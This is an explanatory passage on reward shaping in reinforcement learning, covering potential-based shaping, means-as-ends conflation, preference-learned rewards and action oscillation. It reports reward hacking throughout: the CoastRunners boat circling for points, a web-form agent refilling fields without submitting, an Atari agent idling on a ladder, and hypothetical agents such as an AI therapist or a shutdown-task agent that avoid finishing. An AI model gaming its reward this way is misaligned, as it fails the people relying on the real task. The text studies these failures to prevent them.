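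Later papers often tell the story a little differently. In *ELLA* (2021), a paper on agents that follow instructions in ordinary language, the bicycle circles the goal. In the original account it circled its starting point, so it may never have come near the goal. In *Shaping*, a 2024 lecture, Parr gives another possible cause of the circling, a bonus for staying balanced. If turning toward the goal risks a fall, an agent with this bonus may do best to keep circling. Penalizing movement away from the goal would fix the loop that Randløv and Alstrøm reported, but not necessarily one caused by a balance bonus.

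Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper is usually cited for the example of a robot soccer player that got stuck beside the ball. In Parr's account, the designers supplement the natural reward for scoring with one for getting the ball, and the agent then "vibrates", touching the ball repeatedly without trying to score. If a touch earns a tenth of what a goal earns, the agent can touch the ball on every second step, and play stops after a goal, then endless touching at $\gamma = 0.99$ is worth about five goals. The player vibrates because each new touch earns a reward, though it may look as if its controller is switching motor commands too fast.

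OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers trained an agent to play the boat-race game CoastRunners using the game's own score, with no added reward for progress. They assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. But CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route, and none directly for moving round the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

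Most people who play a racing game try to win the race, so human players' scores don't show how many points a person could collect by circling too. A more useful comparison is with racing the course normally, and OpenAI found that the agent scored higher in the lagoon than any boat could that way. Because the targets reappeared, the agent could keep earning points from them after a race would have ended. The loop was therefore a better policy for that reward function.

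The same pattern occurs in training language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from that work, warns about tasks in which a model operates a website by opening pages, filling in fields, reaching a review page and submitting a form. If filling in a field earns points on its own, the model learns to fill in fields repeatedly and never submits anything. The paper recommends withholding points for intermediate steps until the model has achieved the real goal. This removes the loop, but it also removes much of the early guidance the points were meant to provide.

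### Treating a means as an end

In each of these cases, the agent got reward for something useful only as a means to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, asked how large such an error must be to do serious harm. They call the things a person wants for their own sake *terminal goals*, and those wanted only as steps toward them *instrumental goals*.

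Their analysis covers an endless run and scores a policy by its long-run average reward per step, with no discount for delay. This makes the agent as far-sighted as possible, which is the setting where the corridor loop was worst. The reward $r(s)$ measures how good it is to be in a state now. The value $V_*(s)$ measures what the state leads to: the total future reward, relative to the long-run average, if the agent follows the best policy from there. An instrumental goal has a high value but a low reward.

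A proxy reward $\hat r$ *conflates* reward and value if it is, apart from its scale and zero point, a mixture of the two:

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

Here $c$ is a positive number and $k$ is any constant, and neither changes the ranking of policies. The degree of conflation, $\beta$, is above 0 and at most 1. When $\beta$ is small, the proxy is close to the true reward, and when $\beta = 1$, the proxy rewards only value.

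The example that Marklund and colleagues built has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

- **The common state** has a reward of 0. If the agent chooses "move", it gets to the instrumental goal with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise remains where it is.
- **The instrumental goal** has a reward of −1. "Move" takes the agent to the terminal goal, and "stay" keeps it where it is.
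- **The terminal goal** has a large reward $M$. From there the agent goes back to the common state.

The right policy is always to move. Let $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. The agent then spends 100 steps on average in the common state, followed by one step at each goal. It earns 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Now let the proxy agree with the true reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives 1 in place of −1:

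| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Remain in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the instrumental goal and stay there | −1 | 1 |

Staying at the instrumental goal gets almost five times as much proxy reward as the right policy, because the agent can collect the instrumental goal's reward of 1 at every step but the terminal goal's reward of 20 only about once in a hundred steps. Under the true reward, staying there is the worst possible outcome, since no state has a reward below −1. Someone who read only the list of proxy rewards could easily think the priorities were right, because the terminal goal's reward is 20 times as large and the list doesn't include how often the agent can collect each one.

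Any proxy reward above about 0.198 at the instrumental goal has the same effect as a reward of 1, and 0.198 is less than 1% of the terminal reward. The proxy in the table has a degree of conflation of about 0.10, but with these values of $M$ and $\epsilon$, anything over about 0.06 is enough to produce the effect.

Theorem 1 extends the result to smaller errors. For any minimum degree of conflation $\beta_*$, however slight, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average reward of −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The proof uses $\epsilon < \beta_*/3$ and $M > 9/\beta_*^2$, so a $\beta_*$ of 0.1 means a terminal reward above 900. These limits are only conditions for the proof, and the table shows the same failure at a terminal reward of 20.

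The theorem shows that no degree of conflation is safe in every environment, though a given degree can be safe in some. With $M$ and $\epsilon$ fixed at the values in the table, for example, a proxy with a degree of 0.05 still leads to the right policy. Even if the error is small, a designer has to consider how often the agent can reach the real goal.

### Two conditions on the environment

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make a task sensitive to this error. First, some states have high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Second, some states have high value and the agent can visit them often, although their true reward is well below average. The terminal goal is a state of the first kind because of the long wait in the common state, and the instrumental goal is of the second kind because the agent can stay there.

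The harm depends heavily on the first condition, as changing $\epsilon$ shows. If $\epsilon$ is 1, the agent gets back to the terminal goal every three steps. The same faulty proxy then gives the right policy 7 per step and staying at the instrumental goal only 1, so the error does no harm. The two policies earn the same when the average wait is 19 steps. A designer who tested the proxy in a simulator that restarted quickly after each success might therefore miss the loop, which would appear only with longer waits.

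The corridor has both properties in an extreme form, since the agent can enter the goal only once per episode but can visit the cells beside it as often as it likes. Many real tasks are similar, because people usually stop working on a task once it is done. Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, and the periods get longer over time. If the proxy rewards each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist gets the most reward by repeating the short exercise and never moving on. They also imagine an agent whose task is to shut itself down. If it gets some reward for each step toward shutdown, it may do best to stay on and keep taking such steps.

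These examples are arguments by analogy. Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and the paper leaves a general theorem for environments with the two properties to future work. It also says that its definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a faulty reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The bicycle and boat examples suggest that the problem extends beyond the case the theorem covers, but they don't show how much conflation a given task can tolerate.

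### How human choices can create the same loop

After the CoastRunners result, OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. This might have worked if someone had watched the agent circle and given that behavior a low rating. But a reward function learned from human choices can also contain the error that produces loops.

In the common method, a person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The program assumes that the choice depends on the total reward within each clip. It models the probability that the person picks clip $h$ over clip $h'$ as

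$$\sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s_t) - \sum_t r(s'_t)\Big),$$

where $s_t$ and $s'_t$ are the states in the two clips and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It then searches for the rewards that best explain the choices.

People probably judge a clip partly by where it is heading. They tend to prefer a clip that ends just before a success to one that doesn't end close to success. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the value of the last state, $V_*(s_T)$, to each clip's total. The person in their model still wants only the terminal goal.

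Theorem 2 covers the case where the program fits its own model to choices that people make in the other way. Suppose that each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, that the comparisons link all the states together, and that there is unlimited data. The reward from the shared first state cancels out, so the choice depends only on the values of the two states where the steps end. The program's model has a term for reward but none for value, so the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation of reward with value.

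With the numbers from the example, and the common state set to 0, the learned rewards are about 18.6 for the instrumental goal and 19.8 for the terminal goal. Staying at the instrumental goal therefore earns 18.6 per step by the learned reward, and always moving earns about 0.38. Theorem 3 confirms that in this example the agent always ends up with a true reward of −1, as long as

$$M > \frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2}.$$

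At $\epsilon = 0.01$, a terminal reward of 1.02 is enough to cause the failure. Theorem 1 required a large reward and a long wait, but this failure occurs at every $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 if $M$ exceeds the limit. The error comes from the program's assumption about what a choice means. The person in the model knows the correct value of every state, so more data or better-informed judges wouldn't help. With longer clips, the learned reward would be a mixture of reward and value.

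Some rewards that reflect a person's foresight don't have this effect. Marklund and colleagues discuss work by Knox and others (2024) on the *advantage* of an action, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state under the best policy. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. An agent rewarded with the advantage can't gain from a loop, because no step earns more than 0, and its best policies are the same as under the true reward. But Knox and others found that agents did poorly in episodic tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. In principle, a small positive error is enough to make a loop rewarding again if the agent can repeat the action where the error occurs.

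In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games using rewards learned from human choices and example play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. According to Marklund and colleagues, the learned reward function rewarded getting close, and the agent stayed at the top rung of the ladder indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and therefore the reward.

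In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding and collected reward from the learned reward function without scoring in the game. Sometimes it jumped toward the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues take the missed jumps as a sign that this function rewarded almost catching the suspect, a fault they consider separate from conflation.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* reports lasting reward hacking, including these loops, only when the researchers had frozen the human feedback, so that the agent went on training against a reward function nobody was correcting. When people kept comparing new clips during training, they could see the agent stuck on the ladder and prefer something else. This supports OpenAI's suggestion about feedback, at least for behaviour as easy to spot as standing still on a ladder. But feedback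 doesn't remove the underlying fault. In the therapist example, the agent may find another instrumental goal to repeat after the provider has corrected one loop.

### Limiting what a loop can earn

A simpler way to stop a loop is to give each progress reward only once. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) did this for an agent that travelled through street-level images. The agent reached its goal when it came within 100 metres, but it began earning smaller rewards at 200 metres. These grew as it approached, to half the goal reward at 150 metres and 90% at 110 metres. Without a limit, walking back and forth near the goal would soon have earned more than arriving. The agent could therefore collect an early reward only once at each location, and only if it was getting closer to the goal. It could still earn slightly more by taking a longer route that passed more locations.

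*ELLA* handles bonuses for completed subtasks in a similar way. The agent can earn the bonus for each instruction only once per episode. If it completes the whole task, the program subtracts the bonuses at the end, so a successful episode has the same return as it would without them. Unsuccessful episodes keep their bonuses, because the agent needs that guidance most when it hasn't yet succeeded. An agent can therefore still earn reward by failing, but only a limited amount. With once-only rewards, the state has to include a record of which bonuses the agent has already received. Otherwise, the same move in the same place earns different rewards for no reason the agent can detect.

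Designers can instead take the reward back when the agent loses progress. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out long visual tasks, calls a progress reward *loop-neutral* if the rewards along every closed path add up to zero. With such a reward, and progress measured as a number between 0 and 1, an agent that makes progress, loses it and regains it earns no more than if it had kept it the first time.

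One tempting reward, the agent's current level of progress at every step, fails this test because standing still becomes a positive reward cycle of length one. Over 20 steps, an agent that advances steadily from 0.05 to 1 collects 10.5 in total, while an agent that stays at 0.8 collects 16 and never finishes. The second agent's lead grows in proportion to the length of the task.

In the corridor, a penalty of 1 for each step back makes the rewards for a round trip add up to zero, so pacing was worth only about 0.5 in the last column of the first table. It was worth more than zero because the agent collects its first reward before its first penalty, and discounting makes the later penalty count for less. *ViStep-RL* proves that the only loop-neutral rewards are differences between the number assigned to the new level of progress and the number assigned to the old one. Potential-based shaping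 uses such differences and also corrects for the discount.

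## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out how to make rewards for progress cancel out even when later rewards count for less. The designer first gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is usually higher for states that look closer to success. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns a shaping reward of

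$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the task's own reward. Their theorem says that the optimal policies for the combined reward are exactly the optimal policies for the task's own reward, whatever potentials the designer picks.

### Why the shaping cancels out

Add up the shaping rewards along any path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, with the usual discounting:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

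Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after $N$ steps the sum reduces to $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term shrinks to zero as $N$ grows if the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. The agent's actions don't affect $\Phi(s_0)$, so shaping changes the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount.

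In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal: −3, −2 and −1 in cells 3, 2 and 1, and 0 at the goal. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the shaping rewards for the three forward steps are 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, for a discounted total of 3. An agent that paces forever between cells 3 and 2 alternately receives 1.02 and −0.97, which also gives a discounted total of 3, compared with 50.3 under the simple progress bonus. Walking to the goal is worth more, 12.8, because it also earns the reward for reaching the goal.

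The pacing agent still gains about 0.06 on each round trip, but this is harmless because an agent that stood still in cell 3 would collect 0.03 per step and end up with the same discounted total of 3. When potentials are negative and $\gamma$ is below 1, the rewards around a loop can therefore add up to a positive number even though the loop gives the agent no advantage.

Leaving out the $\gamma$ in the formula can change the best policy. Suppose the potentials are 30, 40 and 50 in cells 3, 2 and 1, and 0 at the goal, and a programmer rewards the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. From cell 1, entering the goal is worth $10 - 50 = -40$, while pacing between cells 1 and 2 forever is worth about −5, so the agent never enters. With the correct formula, entering is still worth −40 but pacing is worth −50, so the agent enters.

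The result also applies to policies that are not optimal. Klassen's lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* points out that shaping lowers the value of every policy in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so a policy within 0.1 of the best return with shaping is also within 0.1 without it. This matters in practice because training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy.

### In what sense the form is necessary

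Conversely, if $F$ is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, no policy that is optimal with shaping is optimal without it. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates this converse in full.

Suppose that, from each state $s$, every continuation earns the same total shaping reward $T(s)$. Then a step from $s$ to $s'$ must earn $T(s) - \gamma T(s')$, which is the potential-based form with $\Phi = -T$. So if $F$ has any other form, two continuations from some state earn different shaping totals. If the continuation with the lower shaping total earns more task reward, but by less than the difference in shaping, then shaping reverses which one is better. A full proof also has to build an environment that gives the agent those two options.

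Despite the converse, other shaping rewards can still leave the best policy unchanged in some tasks. The simple progress bonus did so in the corridor at $\gamma = 0.9$, where pacing was worth 5.3. But if the goal gave 3 instead of 10, walking there would be worth only 5.1, so pacing would be better. A designer who uses such a bonus therefore has to check it for each task.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) considers a designer who knows which transitions are possible but nothing else about the dynamics. Even with this knowledge, potential-based shaping (with bounded potentials) is the only added reward that is safe for every task reward, provided the agent has separate actions for reaching different next states.

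A designer who knows the environment exactly has more freedom. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out every change to a reward function that keeps the same set of optimal policies in a given environment:

| Change to the reward function | What stays the same | What the designer has to know |
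|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Ranking of all policies | Nothing |
| Potential-based shaping | Ranking of all policies | The discount factor, and where episodes end |
| Redistribute reward among an action's possible next states, keeping its average | Ranking of all policies | The transition probabilities |
| Any optimality-preserving change | Only which policies are best | The transition probabilities, the discount factor and the best actions in every state |

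Redistributing reward between an action's outcomes without changing the average depends on knowing their exact probabilities. Suppose an action succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the reward for success by 1 and lowering the reward for failure by 4 leaves the average unchanged. If the floor gets slippery and the action succeeds only half the time, the same change lowers the average reward by 1.5 and may lead the agent to avoid the action.

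The kind of change in the last row includes all the others. To make such a change, the designer picks any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state, then sets the rewards so that the average reward for a best action, plus the discounted average of $\Psi$ in the next state, equals $\Psi(s)$. For every other action, the sum must be lower. The step penalty of 1 in the corridor is a change of this kind if reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, but not if there is a side exit and the goal is 16 steps away.

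Skalse and colleagues also found that the first two rows differ for agents trained with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour. Multiplying the rewards changes what such an agent learns, because the rewards then count for more relative to the bonus, but potential-based shaping doesn't, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

### Potentials from distance and subgoals

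Any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, so the designer can choose one that speeds up learning. The lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* suggests using an estimate of $V^*(s)$, the value of each state under the best policy. If the estimate were perfect, the best action in every state would have an average shaped reward of 0 and every other action would have a lower one, so the agent would only have to look one step ahead.

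Ng, Harada and Russell tested this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave −1, there was no discounting, and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An attempt to move toward the goal therefore brought the agent about 0.8 cells closer on average, and they estimated the value of a state as

$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{\text{distance to the goal}}{0.8},$$

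counting distance in horizontal and vertical moves. A successful step toward the goal then earns $-1 + 1.25 = 0.25$, and a step away earns −2.25. Agents learned faster with this potential than without shaping, and even half of it helped.

In a second grid, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t,$$

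where $n$ is the number of flags collected and $t$ is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. If $t$ is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. The state includes a record of the flags, so the agent can't collect the same 10 twice. This rough potential sped up learning, as did a more carefully tuned version.

These grids were small, and a good estimate was easy to write down. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a paper on humanoid walking, describes earlier work in which a simulated two-legged robot learned faster with potentials based on reference movements. The gain depended strongly on the quality of those movements.

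### The link to initial Q-values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that an agent can get the same guidance without any shaping reward. Take two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping reward. The other doesn't, but each of its initial Q-values is higher by $\Phi(s)$. If the two tables still differ by exactly $\Phi$ when both agents experience the same step, the second agent's correction is

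$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big] = r + F(s,s') + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

The right-hand side is the first agent's correction. Both tables change by the same amount, so they still differ by $\Phi$. That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best, or by how much. Agents that choose actions by comparing Q-values, as nearly all do, therefore behave identically. Wiewiora concludes that in an environment with separate table entries for each state, a designer should set the initial values instead of using shaping.

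The equivalence also connects shaping to the results on exploration. Koenig's agent explored in an orderly way when the goal gave a reward of 1 and all estimates started at 1. By Wiewiora's result, this agent behaves like one whose estimates start at 0 and whose ordinary states have a potential of 1. The second agent gets $0.99 - 1 = -0.01$ for each ordinary step, which is the action penalty on a smaller scale. With a potential of −1, each ordinary step instead earns +0.01, and the agent repeats whatever it has already tried. Both potentials leave the best policy unchanged, but with a potential of −1 the agent may take exponentially long to find the goal.

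Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the starting Q-values matter. In a 25-by-25 grid with the ideal potential, $V^*$, agents whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, but agents that started at −1 or 1 had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. This fits the earlier maze results, in which high starting values made agents keep exploring and low ones made them circle.

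They propose to correct the mismatch by adding a constant to the potentials of all non-terminal states. If an ordinary step gives a task reward of $r$, and the Q-values start at $Q_i$, the constant is

$$\frac{b}{\gamma-1}, \qquad b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_i - r.$$

This shifts the reward for every ordinary step by $b$, so that moves to a clearly higher potential raise the agent's estimates and moves to a lower one reduce them. An experiment in a grid with a reward only at the goal tested three starting values and several shifts. Only the agents whose shift matched their starting value learned the task within 250,000 steps.

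Even with the right shift, small improvements can still earn a negative shaping reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, moving from a potential of 50 to 50.4 earns $0.99 \times 50.4 - 50 = -0.10$, so the agent initially learns to avoid a step in the right direction. Müller and Kudenko reduce this effect with potentials that grow exponentially.

The choice of the constant shift $b$ mattered more in their tests with neural networks, where it could ruin the result. In Cart Pole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and gets 1 for every step until it fails. The potential was higher the closer the pole was to vertical. Agents learned faster and better than without shaping when $b$ was zero or less, but they hardly kept the pole up at all when it was positive. A positive shift gives a large reward for ending the episode, which in this task means failing. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up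 speed to climb a hill and gets −1 per step, only agents with shifts of 0 and 1 learned the task reliably.

In theory, all these shifts have the same optimal policies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a given training run will find one. A neural network has no table of initial values to set, and it has to fit the shaped Q-values, $Q - \Phi$, which may be easier or harder to represent than the originals.

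### Potentials at the end of an episode

The telescoping sum left out a term, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, which vanishes in an endless run. If the episode stops after $N$ steps, it stays:

$$\text{shaped return} = \text{original return} + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent's actions determine where the episode ends, so this term can change the best policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, each one step away from a state with potential 0. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without shaping, the agent should choose the reward of 100. Shaping makes the two choices worth $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent chooses the state with a reward of 0 at any discount factor above about 0.1.

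The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ earlier suggested cancelling the shaping reward for the final step instead, but that only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the end can also have different potentials.

Adding a constant reward to every step is an example of the same mistake. Adding 1 per step in the corridor is equivalent to giving every ordinary state a potential of −100, since $0.99 \times (-100) + 100 = 1$. Moving from there to a final state with potential 0 should earn another 100, so the goal reward had to rise from 10 to 110 to keep the ranking of the policies the same.

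Time limits need the same treatment. If a program cuts an episode off after 250 steps, the last state's potential must count as zero in that episode, even if the agent passes through the same state in other episodes. But this correction can mislead an agent during training. In Müller and Kudenko's grid, where each step gave a reward of −1 and estimates started at 0, the matching shift lowered every ordinary potential by 20, so being cut off anywhere gave an extra reward of 20. Some agents got stuck returning to a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time, while others learned the task very quickly. In principle, more exploration would have freed the stuck agents.

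The rule also applies when several agents learn together. Shaping then preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Grześ describes a two-step game with outcomes worth 10, 9 and −10 to both players. If the worst outcome keeps a large enough potential, the strategies that lead to it become a new equilibrium.

### Uses in language-model training

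A potential can be wrong without changing the best policy, so it is a natural place to use advice from another model. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes potentials from a model that interprets images, and *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) takes them from a language model. The latter contrasts this with Text2Reward and Eureka, in which a language model writes the code for a dense reward function. An error in that code can change the best policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) also uses rewards written by a language model, and states that they are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. It warns that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change the best policy.

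When the agent is a language model writing a response, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. If finished responses have a potential of zero, and the same discount factor applies throughout, potential-based shaping changes the return of every response to a prompt by the same amount. It can give the model earlier feedback on which parts of a response helped, but it can't make a bad response score higher than a good one. A bonus added to the score of finished responses is therefore not potential-based shaping if some responses get a larger bonus than others.

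*Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential of this kind, based on a model of response length, and notes that the standard guarantee assumes the potential stays fixed while the policy trains. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* instead relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the potential may change during training. These claims are compatible if the program subtracts, when the agent leaves a state, the same number it added when the agent arrived. The sum then still telescopes, but it would not if the potential changed in between and the program subtracted the new number.

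Two recent papers use the theorem mainly as a guide. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a model to write proofs that the program Lean can check. The ideal potential would be the true value of each partial proof, which would reward valid steps and penalise the first error. Nobody knows those values, so the paper uses the construction only to describe a good signal and claims no guarantee. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which is about training a controller for the software around a language model, proves a version of the theorem for fixed-length episodes but sets all potentials to zero in its experiments. Neither paper is therefore evidence that the guarantee holds in large-scale training.

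Curiosity bonuses raise another difficulty because they depend on what the agent has already seen as well as its current state. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) extends both halves of the theorem to this case by letting the potential depend on the agent's whole history. However, according to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), an earlier method for converting arbitrary rewards into potential-based ones guarantees only that the first action in an episode is optimal.

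### When the task's own reward is wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of any reward function, including a faulty one. If each ordinary step in the corridor gives +1, wandering is worth 100 and walking to the goal is worth 11.8. Shaping with the distance potential adds 3 to both, so the agent still never enters the goal. In the boat race, a potential for progress round the course would not have changed how much more reward the boat got from circling in the lagoon than from finishing.

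For the same reason, a potential can't serve as a penalty. Suppose a designer wants to protect the vase in cell 2 and lowers the potential of every state with a broken vase by 5, except at the goal, where potentials must be zero. The agent loses 4.95 when it breaks the vase, then gains 0.05 on the next step and 5 on entering the goal. After discounting, the total is exactly zero, so the route through the vase is still the best one. A penalty meant to change what the agent does has to go into the task's own reward, where later shaping rewards won't cancel it.

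## Rapidly alternating actions in continuous control

A drone's flight controller sends new commands to the motors many times a second, and each command can take any value within a range. Researchers call tasks like this *continuous control*. Agents trained on them are prone to action oscillation, changing their commands sharply from one step to the next even though the state has barely changed. A drone can follow its pilot's instructions closely while its motor commands jump up and down.

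Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effects of this oscillation on a real drone. They tested the best agent from Neuroflight, an earlier project that trained flight controllers in simulation. It tracked the pilot's commands about as well as a conventional controller, with an average error of 5.2 degrees per second against 5.0, but drew 22.9 amperes against 8.1. The oscillation could overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable. Most of the other Neuroflight agents did not transfer well to the real drone. Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, also list mechanical wear and safety hazards, and Li and van Kampen (2025) warn that oscillating commands can compromise the stability of a flight control system.

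Mysore and colleagues also defined a *smoothness score*, which later papers use. It splits the recorded commands into waves of different frequencies and weights the size of each wave by its frequency:

$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i$$

Here $M_i$ is the size of the wave with frequency $f_i$, $n$ is the number of waves, and $f_s$ is the number of commands per second. A lower score means smoother control. A command that flips at every step has a frequency of $f_s/2$, the highest the recording can capture, and adds $M/n$ to the score. A wave of the same size that takes 20 steps per cycle adds a tenth as much.

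A low score can also mean that the agent does very little, so the score is only useful alongside the return. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Mysore and colleagues found that agents trained with an algorithm called DDPG scored 0.0027, while agents trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) scored 0.0065. But the DDPG agents earned an average return of 225, compared with 3,366 for the SAC agents.

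### Why controllers oscillate

The simplest cause is a reward function that doesn't penalize changes in the command. Suppose the reward depends only on the distance to a target. One controller corrects 20% of the error at each step, so 80% of it remains. Another corrects 180%, so it overshoots and ends up with 80% of the error on the other side. Both are equally far from the target at every step, so they get the same return, even though the second reverses its motor each time.

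A reward function can also make extreme commands the best ones. Suppose a cart has to travel 1 metre from rest and stop, its acceleration can't exceed 1 m/s² in either direction, and the agent receives a penalty for every moment it takes. The best plan is to accelerate fully for one second and brake fully for the next. At half the acceleration, the trip takes 2.8 seconds instead of 2. Engineers call control that uses only the extremes *bang-bang control*. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) solved continuous-control tasks with policies that choose between two values for each control.

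The cart switches only once, so bang-bang control doesn't always mean oscillation. Oscillation becomes a problem when the agent has to hold a position, because a controller that uses only full force left and full force right can stay near a target only by alternating between them.

Whether extreme commands are best depends on how the reward treats effort. Suppose a command $a$ between −1 and 1 adds $ba$ to the return. The best command is then 1 or −1 for any nonzero $b$, however small. If the reward also subtracts $ca^2$, the best command is $b/(2c)$ when that is within the limits, so a small $b$ leads to a gentle command. If it subtracts $c|a|$ instead, the best command is still 1 or −1 when $|b|$ is above $c$, and 0 when it is below.

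The other two causes lie outside the reward function. Real sensors are noisy, and a policy that reacts strongly to small changes in its input turns that noise into motion. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the speed at which the command changes as

$$\left\|\frac{da}{dt}\right\| \;\le\; \left\|J\,\frac{ds}{dt}\right\| + \|J\|\left\|\frac{d\epsilon}{dt}\right\|,$$

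where $s$ is the true state, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $J$ (the Jacobian) describes how strongly the command responds to each input. They added noise to the observations of agents they had already trained. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the smoothness score of agents trained with PPO, another common algorithm, rose from 1.16 without noise to 1.94 at the highest noise level. The policies and the reward function were the same throughout, so the noise accounts for the whole increase.

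Finally, training may fail to find the best policy. Mysore and colleagues built a tracking task with no noise or complicated physics, in which each command moves the agent by the commanded amount. The best command equals the remaining distance, so the reward function already favored a smooth policy. Agents instead learned something close to a two-valued policy and oscillated around the target. Mysore and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to oscillate early in training and never escaped from that local optimum. They also found that agents were more prone to oscillate when they could send commands much faster than the machine could respond.

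*LipsNet++* (Song, Chen et al., 2025) names two fundamental causes of rapidly alternating actions: observation noise and a policy that isn't smooth. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why training produced such a policy. It may have been the best policy for the reward function, or the optimiser may have got stuck on a worse one.

The entropy bonus in algorithms such as SAC is a borderline case, because it is part of the training objective but not of the task's reward. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, argue that the bonus makes oscillation worse. But Mysore and colleagues found that SAC agents were much smoother on two of four tasks than agents trained with DDPG or TD3, neither of which has an entropy bonus. They guess that randomness helps an agent explore and so find smoother policies.

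### Charging for changes of command

If a reward function doesn't penalize rapidly alternating actions, the obvious fix is to add a penalty. Suppose a carriage on a rail starts 2.5 cm from its target. At each step, the motor can move it 1 cm left (command −1), move it 1 cm right (command 1) or leave it in place (command 0). The reward at each step is minus the distance to the target after the move. An episode lasts 20 steps, and rewards are not discounted.

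The carriage can get no closer than 0.5 cm. Once there, it can rest, or it can hop across the target and back forever, always 0.5 cm away. Now let the reward subtract a charge for each unit of change in the command:

| Behaviour | Total change in command | Return, no charge | Return, charge of 1 | Return, charge of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move twice, then rest | 2 | −11 | −13 | −61 |
| Move, then hop across the target | 35 | −11 | −46 | −886 |
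| Never move | 0 | −50 | −50 | −50 |

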